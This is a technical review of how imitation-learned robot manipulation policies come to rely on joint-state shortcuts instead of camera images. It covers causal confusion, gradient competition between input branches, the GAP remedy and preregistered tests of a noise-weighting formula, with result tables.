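# Proprioceptive and timestep shortcuts in visuomotor manipulation policies

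## What a manipulation policy is given and what counts as a shortcut

A visuomotor policy is a learned controller that maps camera images, and usually other inputs, to robot actions. In manipulation, where a robot arm picks up, moves or assembles objects, engineers mostly train these policies by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the person's actions. Besides the images, the network usually receives the robot's proprioceptive state ("the state" for short), which consists of readings of the robot's own body: its joint angles, the pose (position and orientation) of its end-effector, and how far the gripper is open. The end-effector is the tool at the end of the arm, here nearly always a gripper.

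Proprioceptive readings are compact and exact, and they predict the demonstrated actions well. This makes them useful, but it can also lead the robot to carry out the motion it learned even though the object has moved. Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether a policy should receive these readings at all.

### Behaviour cloning

The usual training method is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recordings. Each recording pairs an observation $o_t$ with the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took at that moment. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, use a loss that adds up one term for each recorded pair. With the pairs numbered from 1 to $N$, it is

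$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to the demonstrator's action in pair $i$. Training adjusts the weights until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. For a policy that outputs a single action, the common choice is the squared error $\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$, which Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, use in their analysis.

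This loss doesn't account for whether the task succeeded or why the demonstrator moved as they did. Any input that helps predict the recorded action lowers it. The loss is also an open-loop measure, meaning that it scores outputs against recorded data. A working robot runs closed loop, so each action changes what the cameras and joint sensors report next, and a small error can carry the arm into situations that no demonstration covers. A policy with a low loss can therefore have a low success rate. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of choosing among the saved versions of a policy. Choosing the version with the lowest validation loss, or the last one, gave a success rate 10% to 100% lower than the best version's.

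### Inputs and outputs

A typical policy receives one or more views of the scene, a close-up from a camera on the wrist, the robot's state and, if it handles several tasks, a written instruction. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot executes before querying the policy again. A few designs recur in the literature on shortcuts, and they differ in how they take in the state.

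- ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), controls two arms from four cameras and 14 joint readings. A linear layer turns the readings into one vector, which enters the network alongside 1,200 vectors of image features.
- Diffusion Policy, from Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of actions. The latest few observations, state included, condition every refinement step.
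- *π0* (2024) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It projects the joint angles into the model and processes them, together with the actions, in a separate set of weights called the action expert. Its successor in *π0.5* (2025) rounds the readings and feeds them in as text.
- GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, passes an encoding of the state directly to the module that generates actions, according to the overview of designs by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*

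The readings that make up "the state" vary between studies, so a result about "adding the state" depends on which readings the experimenters added. Lu and colleagues use seven numbers, six for the gripper's pose and one for its opening. The π0 model takes joint angles, in a vector padded with zeros to the 18 dimensions of the largest robot in its training data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues use 16 numbers, including the position of a mobile base in the room. They point out that the base's position is localization, so its effect cannot count as purely internal motor feedback.

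Some policies also receive a history of past observations, or a time stamp. This is useful because human demonstrators pause, and during a pause the images and joint angles stay the same while the right action depends on how long the pause has lasted. The ACT paper gives this as one argument for predicting actions in chunks, because a policy can reproduce a pause without any record of the past if the whole pause falls inside one chunk. History can help a great deal. On a simulated task in which two arms hand over a hammer, Mandlekar and colleagues measured 71.3% success for a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and 17.3% for plain behaviour cloning. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model in the π0 line that accepts up to six past frames per camera, one second apart, with the matching past states. During training, the history is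 left out of 30% of samples.

A policy's actions can be absolute targets or relative changes, and they can apply to the joints or to the gripper. ACT outputs absolute joint positions, and its developers saw worse performance when they used changes in joint position instead. π0.7 can output joint or end-effector commands, depending on a word in the prompt. Much of the work on shortcuts uses relative end-effector actions, which are displacements from the current gripper pose. If $p_t$ is that pose, the policy outputs $\Delta p_t$ and the next pose is $p_t \oplus \Delta p_t$, where $\oplus$ composes the translations and the rotations.

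Whether a policy outputs joint changes or gripper displacements matters when objects move. Suppose someone raises the table by ten centimetres and the gripper hovers at the same height above it as before. The wrist camera shows the same picture and the correct gripper displacement is the same, but the joint angles are different. Zhao, Lu and colleagues note that a change in joint angles, $\Delta\theta_t$, moves the gripper by $\Delta p_t = f(\Delta\theta_t, \theta_t)$, which depends on the current angles $\theta_t$. A policy that sees only the picture and outputs joint changes would therefore move the gripper wrongly at the new height, while one that outputs gripper displacements would not.

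Chunk length limits how long the robot can act without a new observation. The π0.7 model predicts 50 steps and executes 15 or 25 of them, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on a robot running at 50 steps per second.

### The pen and the holder

Zhao, Lu and colleagues had operators record 300 demonstrations of picking up a pen and putting it in a pen holder. The table was always 80 cm high. The pen's starting position varied within a small area, but the holder never moved.

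Just after the gripper closes on the pen, it still has to cover the displacement $h - x$, where $x$ is the gripper's position and $h$ is the position where it must release the pen, both in the robot's coordinates. A policy can estimate this displacement from the images by locating the holder relative to the gripper. But $h$ is the same in every demonstration, so the network can also store it as a constant in its weights, read $x$ from the state and compute $h - x$ without using the images. On the recorded data, the two solutions give identical actions and an identical loss. If the holder is then shifted by $d$, the image-based solution outputs $h + d - x$, which is correct, while the state-based one still outputs $h - x$ and releases the pen a distance $d$ from the right place. The real policy with state input did fail when the experimenters changed the height of the table.

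A shortcut is an input that predicts the right action in the demonstrations but not when conditions change. Whether an input is a shortcut therefore depends on the dataset. If the operators had moved the holder between demonstrations, $x$ alone would not have predicted $h - x$, and the joint readings would not have been a shortcut to the holder's position. Using relative actions is not enough to prevent the problem, because $h - x$ is a relative action.

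Other uses of the state are legitimate. One is servoing, the continual correction of a movement by comparing where the arm is with where it should be. In ACT, the force the arm applies depends on the gap between the commanded and actual joint positions, so a policy that knows the actual positions can better control how hard it presses. Another use is detecting that the gripper holds something. If the fingers stop halfway after a command to close, there is an object between them, which the fingers may hide from the camera. Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction between phases of a task. While the arm continues a movement, the state is a good guide. In a motion-transition phase, where the motion changes and the robot must locate its target, the policy needs vision because the state contains no information about where the object is.

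A practical way to tell the two kinds of use apart is to ask whether the relation would still hold if someone moved the object. The joint angles give the gripper's position wherever the holder is, but they give the holder's position only while the holder stays in place. The gripper's opening is an intermediate case, because half-closed fingers indicate that something is in the grip but not that it is the pen.

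Proprioceptive state is a legitimate input, but a policy does not necessarily need it. A motor controller below the policy reads the joint sensors and drives each joint towards its target, and it still does this when the policy no longer receives the state.

### Removing an input before or after training

Results from state-free policies and from state masking mean different things. A state-free policy is trained and used without the state. In state masking, the policy is trained with the real readings, and experimenters replace them at test time with zeros, a mean or some other value.

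If a policy collapses when its state input is masked, it had come to depend on the state. The task may still not require the state, because a state-free policy trained on the same demonstrations might have learned to get what it needs from the images. The collapse also does not prove that the policy used a shortcut, because masking disrupts legitimate servoing too. Since zero is usually a real joint angle, setting the state to zero may give the network the wrong arm position rather than no information. The success of a state-free policy shows that the images were sufficient, but not what a policy with state input would have relied on. Zhao, Chen and colleagues therefore base their claims about design on separately trained systems, not on disturbing the inputs of a single trained one.

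### Causal confusion and three conflicting reports

The general problem predates current robot policies. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks that learn to drive a car from the same recordings. Both see the view through the windscreen, but only one sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Each fits the recordings well, but the extra information makes the network that sees the dashboard drive badly on the road. It has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. Causal confusion means mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for a cause of that action.

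De Haan and colleagues tested the effect illustrated by the car example in standard control problems and Atari games, training policies on the same demonstrations with and without the previous action as an input. All of the policies reached near-zero error on held-out data. When run, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower validation loss but also a lower score. The paper also reproduces results from an earlier driving study in a video-game environment, where giving the network the car's past positions reduced its prediction error (perplexity fell from 0.989 to 0.834) but nearly doubled its collisions (from 3.38 to 6.49). *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later described the general symptom as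 low open-loop loss with poor closed-loop performance. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identified a common form of the problem, in which a policy copies its own past actions.

A robot's joint state, like the brake light, is a product of earlier actions. Hiding the brake light removes no useful information, because it is never a reason to brake. The gripper's position, however, is part of the correct calculation, as the $x$ in $h - x$. Removing it may fix the confusion but also discard something useful, which makes it less surprising that the first reports from manipulation disagreed.

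The earliest of them, from Mandlekar and colleagues in 2021, compared policies given more state with policies given less, so it does not show how a policy without any state would have done. The baseline policies received the gripper's pose and finger positions. One test added the gripper's velocity, and another added joint positions and velocities. Success fell by 49% to 88%, relative to the baseline, for policies that received exact object positions in place of images, and by 2% to 29% for policies with cameras. Mandlekar and colleagues suspected overfitting to information the tasks did not need. Difficulty in reading images cannot explain the larger drop, since those policies received the objects' positions as numbers.

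In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained an open-source policy with relative end-effector actions on 800,000 episodes from many different robots. In an appendix on what had not worked, they wrote that policies with proprioceptive input "seemed generally worse" and suggested causal confusion as a possible cause. They gave no figures, so the remark is best read as the experience of a team that had trained many variants. They still supplied joint readings when they later adapted Octo to a block-lifting task.

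Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite in *Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers*. Their model, HPT, learns from many robots at once and has a separate input module for each robot's cameras and state. On a real sweeping task with about 100 demonstrations, a policy trained from scratch succeeded 26.7% of the time without the state and 43.3% with it. The gap was smaller between two pretrained models that both ended up using the state. Success was 63.3% when the state was added only after pretraining and 70.0% when it was included from the start. All four figures come from this one task.

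The three reports hardly contradict one another, because they differ in their questions, robots, action spaces and amounts of data, and none was designed to test whether a policy could still find an object that had moved. Controlled studies followed in 2025 and 2026. Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained policies with and without the state and then moved the objects. Lu and colleagues started from the disagreement between Octo and HPT and looked for the phases of a task in which combining vision and state fails. Zhao, Chen and colleagues kept the model, the data and the action format fixed and varied only how the state entered the policy and how much of the state's history the policy received.

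## Why training favours the joint state over the camera

In the pen example, the image-based and state-based solutions fitted the recordings equally well. The solution a network learns depends on which input it picks up first during training, and Lu and colleagues argue that this is usually the state. Once the network can predict most of the action from the state, little error remains to train its vision part.

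### The gradient that reaches the vision encoder

The policy they analyse has two branches. An image network turns the camera pictures into a feature vector $f_v$, and a small three-layer network turns the state readings into a feature vector $f_s$. The policy joins the two vectors end to end (concatenation) and passes them to a policy head, which outputs the actions. Because the first layer of the head multiplies the joined vector by a matrix, it in effect adds a state part to a vision part:

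$$\hat{a} = \big(\psi_s(f_s) + \psi_v(f_v)\big) \cdot W_{share} + b$$

Here $\psi_s$ and $\psi_v$ are the two halves of that first layer, and $W_{share}$ and $b$ stand for the rest of the head, which the analysis treats as linear. For a single action value and the squared error, the chain rule gives the gradient for the weights $\omega_v$ of the vision branch:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega_v} = 2(\hat{a} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{a}}{\partial f_v} \cdot \frac{\partial f_v}{\partial \omega_v}$$

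The gradients for the vision and state branches both contain the factor $\hat{a} - a$, the prediction error of the whole policy. If the state branch has already brought $\hat{a}$ close to $a$, the vision weights barely change, however informative the image is.

Lu and colleagues think the state branch learns before the image branch because its signal is much clearer. When a gripper closes, a few pixels change in the image, while the gripper-opening reading goes directly from 1 to 0.

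A made-up example shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose the correct action is a number $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1. The state input is $z$ itself, and the vision input carries the same signal at a tenth of the strength, $0.1z$. The policy predicts $\hat{a} = w_s z + w_v \cdot 0.1z$, so its average squared error is

$$L = (w_s + 0.1\,w_v - 1)^2$$

The derivative with respect to $w_v$ is always a tenth of the derivative with respect to $w_s$, so if both weights start at zero, $w_v$ stays at a tenth of $w_s$ throughout training. The error reaches zero when $w_s + 0.1w_v = 1$, which gives $w_s = 1/1.01 \approx 0.990$ and $w_v \approx 0.099$. Vision then supplies about 1% of the prediction ($0.1 \times 0.099 \approx 0.0099$).

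The weights $w_s = 0$ and $w_v = 10$ would fit the data just as well. A policy trained on the vision input alone would learn $w_v = 10$, but its error would shrink about 101 times more slowly. Suppose the object moves, so that the correct action is $z + d$ and the vision input becomes $0.1(z + d)$, while the state input stays $z$. The policy trained on both inputs outputs $z + 0.0099d$, which corrects for about 1% of the shift.

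The exact split depends on the optimizer. Lu and colleagues train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. In the example, Adam would raise both weights at the same rate and stop near 0.909 for each, so vision would supply about 9%. That is better but still a poor basis for finding an object that has moved.

In real demonstrations, unlike in the example, the two inputs do not carry the same information. Lu and colleagues vary the object's position in every task, and the state does not reveal that position until the robot reaches the object. This leaves some error that only the images can remove. For the argument to hold for real policies, this remaining error must be too small, or come too late in training, for the vision branch to learn properly. It is plausibly small, because the policies receive the last five observations. The state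 input therefore shows how the arm has just been moving, and for most of a trajectory the next action continues that movement.

### Which input wins

The idea that an easily learned signal can keep a network from learning a harder one is older than its use in robotics. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this effect in a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. In one arrangement, the network needs both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly makes the horizontal coordinate sufficient, and the network then does not learn to use the vertical one, because examples it already classifies correctly contribute almost nothing to the gradient. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In its tests on vectors and images, deep networks relied on available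 features more than was statistically justified.

Lu and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that only partly supports their argument. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier that adds together the outputs of two one-layer encoders, one for each kind of input (modality). They proved that joint training produces good features for only some of the modalities, those that happen to correlate better with their encoders' random starting weights. If the starting weights alone decided the outcome, policies would sometimes learn to rely on the camera instead of the joint state.

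An experiment in *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) helps reconcile the two accounts. Many networks trained on two identical copies of an input, such as a grey-scale image of a digit, still relied on one copy and neglected the other, although neither was easier to learn. When the two inputs differed, the networks consistently favoured the same one. So joint training can make a network neglect an input by chance alone, and a difference between the inputs makes it predictable which one is neglected. The difference is large in a manipulation policy, where the joint state is seven clean numbers and the camera input is an image.

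The modality a network learns first is not necessarily the more useful one. In a toy task in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), the network learns one modality first even though the other lowers the loss more.

### Swapping policies in the middle of a task

Lu and colleagues report that policies given camera images and state did 15.8% worse than policies given only images. This closely matches the average gap in percentage points over six groups of tests. With objects inside the range of positions in the demonstrations, the gap was about 10 points in each of two simulators, 22 on a real robot with one arm and 18 on one with two. With objects outside that range, it was 15 points in simulation and 20 on real robots. On one simulated task, inserting a pin into a hole, moving the objects outside the range narrowed the gap from 10 points to 4, with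 both policies doing badly.

To find out when in a task the damage occurs, they ran an intervention on a simulated assembly task in which the arm must find and grasp a part, find a base and fit the part to it. The vision-only policy controlled the arm except during one period of 10 timesteps, when they replaced its actions with those that the vision-and-state policy predicted from the same observations. They repeated this for different periods of the task.

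The swap made little difference during steady motion, such as moving forward, but it noticeably hurt performance during motion-transition phases. Lu and colleagues name two such phases, locating the base and assembling the parts. They conclude that the vision branch of the vision-and-state policy fails when the robot has to locate something.

Part of the damage may come from the handover, since the second policy has to start from wherever the first one left the arm. Errors are also easier to repair in some phases than in others. If the arm drifts a little while moving forward, for example, the vision-only policy has time to correct it afterwards. Swapping in a second vision-only policy would show how much these effects matter. Lu and colleagues came closest to this control in a later run, where they repeated the swap with a policy that also receives the state but was trained with their remedy.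 The damage was much smaller, so the handover alone cannot explain the damage in the first swap.

To test the vision branch directly, they also took it out of a trained vision-and-state policy, froze its weights and trained a new policy head on its features alone. This policy succeeded 61% of the time on assembly and 26% on the pin task, while vision-only policies trained in the usual way reached about 83% and 44%. The images, demonstrations and tasks were the same, so the vision branch had learned less alongside the state input than it would have learned alone. This is better evidence for the gradient explanation than the swap is, because it does not depend on timing or handovers.

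### Slowing the state branch

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), which keeps the state as an input but slows learning in the state branch early in training. GAP has three steps.

The first finds the points in each demonstration where the motion changes. GAP describes the motion between two timesteps by the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Change-point detection then cuts the trajectory into segments so that each of these small movements points in nearly the same direction as its segment as a whole. To do this, the algorithm tries to minimise a total to which each movement adds minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions, a similar term for rotation and a very small one for the gripper's opening. Suppose an arm moves forward for ten equal steps and then down for ten. If the whole motion is one segment,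 its overall direction is diagonal, every step lies 45 degrees away from it, and the position terms add up to about −14. With a cut at the turn, every step points in the same direction as its segment and the total falls to −20, so the algorithm puts the cut there.

Because motion changes gradually rather than at the single instant of a cut, GAP's second step trains an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to estimate the probability $\rho$ that each timestep belongs to a motion-transition phase. The LSTM takes the changes in the state as input and uses the cuts as training labels, with a smaller penalty for errors close to a cut.

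The third step takes place while the policy itself is learning. The vision branch updates as usual, and the weights $\omega_s$ of the state branch follow the rule

$$\omega_s \leftarrow \omega_s - \lambda (1 - \rho)\, \eta\, \nabla_{\omega_s} L$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is a constant, set to 0.3. The higher the estimated probability of a transition, the less the state branch learns from the sample. GAP applies the rule only in the first 50 of 100 epochs (passes through the data). The early timing fits a finding that *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) takes from earlier research, that a network cannot make up for information it missed early on by training longer. It also turned out to matter in practice. On assembly, success was 77% when GAP acted for 10 epochs, 94% for 50 and 72% for 90, compared with 75% for simple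 concatenation. The state branch evidently needs undisturbed training time too.

Some details of the method remain unclear. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the printed rule shortens every step of the state branch to at most 30% of its normal length, even in steady motion. Lu and colleagues write that too small a $\lambda$ dampens the state's gradient too little, but in the printed rule a smaller $\lambda$ dampens it more. Their algorithm also averages $\rho$ over a batch of 128 samples. If these come from random points in the demonstrations, the average will hardly change between batches. GAP would then slow the state branch by almost the same amount in every batch, and much of its benefit might have little to do with phases.

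The tests of the phase estimates do not settle this. Randomly shifting the cuts lowered success on the pin task only from 52% to 49%. Replacing the automatic cuts with human labels lowered success on assembly from 96% to 83%, which suggests that where the cuts fall matters. But the human labellers also marked fewer transitions, so the average $\rho$ probably changed as well. A run that slowed the state branch by a constant factor, without phase estimates, would be more informative.

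### Results by task

Lu and colleagues tested GAP on eight simulated tasks, with five training runs each and 100 trials per evaluation, and on six real tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 20 trials each. They compared it with other methods, including random masking, which hides the state from the policy in a fixed share of training samples.

| Task | Vision only | Vision and state | Random masking | GAP |
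|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 91.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% | 94.2% |
| Assembly | 82.6% | 74.6% | 89.2% | 94.2% |
| Disassembly | 84.4% | 79.6% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| Push to a point behind a wall | 63.2% | 54.4% | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Move a cube between bins | 63.2% | 48.8% | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| Put a hammer in a drawer | 85.8% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 91.0% |
| Stack cubes | 65.8% | 54.6% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
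| Insert a pin into a hole | 43.6% | 33.2% | 47.2% | 53.0% |
| Real: press a button | 18/20 | 12/20 | 18/20 | 20/20 |
| Real: put a cube in a drawer | 14/20 | 11/20 | 14/20 | 17/20 |
| Real: sweep a table with a rag | 9/20 | 5/20 | 7/20 | 13/20 |
| Real, two arms: hand over a block | 15/20 | 12/20 | 15/20 | 18/20 |
| Real, two arms: put a thermos in a bag | 11/20 | 7/20 | 9/20 | 16/20 |
| Real, two arms: lift a lid and pour | 9/20 | 5/20 | 7/20 | 15/20 |

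Compared with using vision alone, simply concatenating the state made Lu and colleagues' policy worse in every row of the table, while adding the state with GAP made it better. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish 18 successes from 20, but the real tasks total 120 trials per method. GAP succeeded in 99 of them, vision only in 76, random masking in 70 and plain concatenation in 52.

Random masking recovered much of the loss in simulation. It averaged 73%, about the same as vision only, while GAP averaged 81%. Masking did better than GAP only on the pushing task, by almost six points. In that task, the wall hides the target point from the camera, but the point is in the same place in every trial. Remembering the location is therefore the right solution, and a policy needs to know where the arm is to use it. When Lu and colleagues used a diffusion-based policy head, GAP did better on this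 task too, with 88% against 83% for masking. Masking might also have done better if it had hidden the state in a different share of samples.

GAP's closest competitor in the table's simulated tasks was MS-Bot, an earlier method that gives the policy information about the current stage of the task. MS-Bot averaged 77%, and its results on the pin and bin tasks were within two points of GAP's, which is about the spread between training runs.

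GAP also improved the vision branch. In the test with frozen features and a new head, success rose from 61% to 74% on assembly and from 45% to 69% with objects in new places. The 74% is still below the 83% of an ordinary vision-only policy, while the complete GAP policy reached 94%. The state must therefore also have contributed to GAP's success.

The state also gave some protection when the experimenters changed the scene's appearance instead of its layout. Coloured lighting, for example, alters the camera image but not the state readings. In simulated assembly under coloured lighting, the vision-only policy succeeded 73% of the time, the policy with plain concatenation 74%, and GAP 90%.

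How the policy combines its inputs also matters. When Lu and colleagues summed the two feature vectors instead of concatenating them, the policy with state reached 95% on assembly without GAP, well above the vision-only policy. On stacking cubes, the same change gave 49%, the worst result of any variant. A drop in performance after adding the state can therefore depend partly on the fusion method, and a study that tries only one method may mistake its effect for that of the state.

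A gap remained after the policies continued to learn from their own attempts. On the bin task, the vision-only policy reached 71%, the policy with plain concatenation 50% and the GAP policy 82%.

### Octo, and the limits of the remedy

The Octo team had remarked, without giving figures, that policies with state input seemed worse. Lu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Octo on four simulated tasks. It averaged 83% with images only, 73% with images and state, and 90% with images, state and GAP, so their explanation holds for at least one large pretrained model. Octo's transformer mixes the inputs and has no separate state branch whose gradient GAP could scale, so they applied GAP only to the small encoder that processes the state before the transformer. For the two-armed robot, they trained a separate policy for each arm because the arms change direction at different times.

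The only limitation they state is that every policy learned from a single type of robot. Models such as Octo and HPT pretrain on many robots, whose state readings differ in number and meaning. It is an open question whether the state crowds out vision in those models too. The gripper also started from the same position in all of their tasks. This makes the state an unusually good guide to what comes next, so the gap might be smaller with varied starting positions.

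GAP also changes only how fast the state branch learns. The policy still receives the state in every training sample, and *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) points out that such methods do not train a policy to handle missing inputs.

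## How the arm's own pose stands in for the object's position

The shortcut in the pen example depended on a holder that never moved. Even when the object moves between demonstrations, about a second into each one the arm's pose roughly indicates the object's position, because a demonstrator who sees the object steers the arm towards it. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) measured how much policies rely on this clue when their other information about the object is noisy.

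Malili's policies receive the object's position as coordinates, not images. They have no image encoder that could learn too slowly, so the gradient competition described by Lu and colleagues is unlikely to explain why they rely on the arm's state. They rely on it because it makes their predictions more accurate in the demonstrations.

### Combining a guess with a noisy reading

Let $W$ be the object's true position along one axis. The policy receives a reading $Y = W + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has standard deviation $s$. The arm's pose and the policy's other noise-free inputs also allow a guess $m$, which is the average position of the object in demonstrations where those inputs had the same values. $V$ is the variance of the guess's error $W - m$, so $\sqrt{V}$ is the guess's typical error in millimetres. Malili calls the guess a proprioceptive anchor.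 A policy can combine it with the reading by moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from one to the other:

$$\hat{W} = m + \alpha\,(Y - m)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the policy follows the reading entirely, and at $\alpha = 0$ it ignores it. The error of this estimate is $\alpha\varepsilon - (1-\alpha)(W - m)$. Because the noise is independent of the guess's error, the average squared error is

$$\alpha^2 s^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 V$$

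Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives $\alpha s^2 = (1-\alpha)V$, and therefore

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2}$$

The reading counts for less when it is noisier or the guess is better. Research on human perception uses the same rule. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* derives it from Bayes' rule for a person who judges a movement by sight and by the sense of balance, with each cue weighted by the inverse of its variance.

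Behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss should produce this weight, at least approximately, because the demonstrator's action depends on the object's true position. If that action changes by $G$ for every millimetre the object moves, the policy's action changes by $\alpha G$ for every millimetre the reading changes. Experimenters can therefore measure $\alpha$ by dividing the sensitivity of a policy trained on noisy readings by that of a policy trained on exact ones.

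### Why the standard prediction failed

Statisticians call the general problem errors-in-variables regression. When an input contains measurement error, a fitted model responds too weakly to that input. In the air-pollution example of *Accounting for measurement error to assess the effect of air pollution*, the estimated effect of exposure is the true effect multiplied by the ratio of the true exposure's variance to the sum of that variance and the error variance. This ratio has the same formula as $\alpha$. If the model has other, exact inputs, $V$ is the variance that remains once those inputs are known.

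Malili first estimated $V$ from the demonstrations of Square, a simulated task in which the robot picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. A linear model that predicted the nut's position from the gripper's position and opening was off by about 30 mm. The nut's starting position had a standard deviation of only 33 mm, so this model got almost no information from the arm's pose. With 12 mm of noise, this estimate gives $\alpha = 900/(900 + 144) = 0.86$.

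The diffusion policies had an $\alpha$ of 0.23. Solving the formula for $V$ gives $V = s^2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or about 43, so these policies acted as if they could guess the nut's position to within about 6.5 mm. The two values of $V$ lead to very different weights on the reading:

| Noise $s$ | $\alpha$ with a guess accurate to 6.5 mm | $\alpha$ with a guess accurate to 30 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 42.25 / (42.25 + 36) = 0.54 | 0.96 |
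| 12 mm | 42.25 / (42.25 + 144) = 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 24 mm | 42.25 / (42.25 + 576) = 0.07 | 0.61 |

The match at 12 mm of noise is not evidence for the formula, because the 6.5 mm value comes from that same measurement. Testing the formula requires measurements at other noise levels.

### Ten predictions at new noise levels

Malili used Square and an easier task, Can, in which the robot moves a can from a large bin to a smaller one. Both tasks come from robomimic, the benchmark of Mandlekar and colleagues, and each has 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator. Malili trained Diffusion Policy and an MLP, a plain feed-forward network, to predict 16 actions at a time, and ran every configuration twice from different random starts. The noise was Gaussian, independent at each timestep, and applied only to the object's position, so the arm readings and demonstrated actions stayed exact.

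Malili measured $\alpha$ at recorded moments between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds into a demonstration, before any grasp, by shifting the object's coordinates 5 mm either way and noting how the predicted movement changed. The measurement is open-loop because the arm's pose comes from the recording.

Malili preregistered the tests, writing down each one's question, decision rule and predicted numbers before its data existed. The errors-in-variables prediction, which failed, was also preregistered. For the new formula, the value of $V$ for each axis and time came from the policies trained at 12 mm. A fixed program then calculated $\alpha$ for the other noise levels before the test policies were trained. In the table, the error is the prediction minus the measurement.

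| Task and learner | Noise | Measured $\alpha$ | Using the policy's $V$ | Error | Errors-in-variables | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, MLP | 6 mm | 0.841 | 0.849 | +0.008 | 0.959 | +0.118 |
| Square, MLP | 24 mm | 0.315 | 0.295 | −0.020 | 0.597 | +0.282 |
| Square, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.431 | 0.525 | +0.094 | 0.960 | +0.529 |
| Square, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.093 | 0.071 | −0.022 | 0.598 | +0.505 |
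| Can, MLP | 6 mm | 0.814 | 0.849 | +0.035 | 0.941 | +0.127 |
| Can, MLP | 24 mm | 0.389 | 0.349 | −0.040 | 0.551 | +0.162 |
| Can, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.527 | 0.542 | +0.015 | 0.946 | +0.419 |
| Can, diffusion | 9 mm | 0.354 | 0.359 | +0.005 | 0.888 | +0.534 |
| Can, diffusion | 18 mm | 0.137 | 0.133 | −0.004 | 0.683 | +0.546 |
| Can, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.087 | 0.082 | −0.005 | 0.564 | +0.477 |

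Predictions using the policy's own $V$ had an average error of 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the standard method. All ten predictions from the policy's $V$ fell within the preset tolerance (0.05 for the MLP on Square at 6 mm and 0.10 for the rest), while none of the standard method's did. The standard method also cannot distinguish between learners, because it uses only the data. At 24 mm on Square, it predicts about 0.60 for both learners, though the real values differ by a factor of three. Malili estimates the error of the implied guess at about 7 mm for the diffusion policies and 15 mm for the MLPs.

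The formula's predictions are slightly too high at low noise and slightly too low at high noise. It implies that the odds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ fall sixteenfold when the noise rises from 6 to 24 mm, but in the table they fell by a factor of 7 to 12. Malili suspects that the arm's pose reveals more at some moments than at others, which a single $V$ doesn't capture. Calculating $V$ separately for each moment removed most of the MLP's error, but a preregistered test of this explanation narrowly failed for diffusion. The tests were also not designed to distinguish the formula from other smooth curves through the 12 mm point.

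The earlier test that the standard method failed provides some further support. It included diffusion policies that received two or four successive readings instead of one. Averaging $n$ independent readings divides the noise variance by $n$, which should multiply the odds by $n$. With one reading, $\alpha$ was 0.187 over all three axes, so the formula gives 0.32 for two readings and 0.48 for four, close to the measured 0.309 and 0.490. The standard method had predicted only a small increase, from 0.58 to 0.65.

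### Is the arm's pose really the source?

A policy could also respond weakly to the reading without using the arm's pose. It might act as if the noise were larger than it is and pull every reading towards the object's average position in the demonstrations. Measuring $\alpha$ cannot distinguish the two explanations, but they predict different errors when the reading is exact.

Suppose the nut lies 30 mm to the left of its average position and $\alpha$ is 0.23. A policy that pulls readings towards the average places the nut only 7 mm to the left, an error of 23 mm. A policy that can guess the nut's position well from the arm's pose starts close to the nut, so it makes little error even though it gives the reading little weight. As a fraction of the nut's distance from the average, the expected bias is $-(1-\alpha)$ in the first case, or −0.77. In the second case it is $-\alpha s^2/\mathrm{Var}(W)$,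 where $\mathrm{Var}(W)$ is the variance of the nut's position across demonstrations. With the Square figures, this is $-0.23 \times 144/33.4^2$, or about −0.03.

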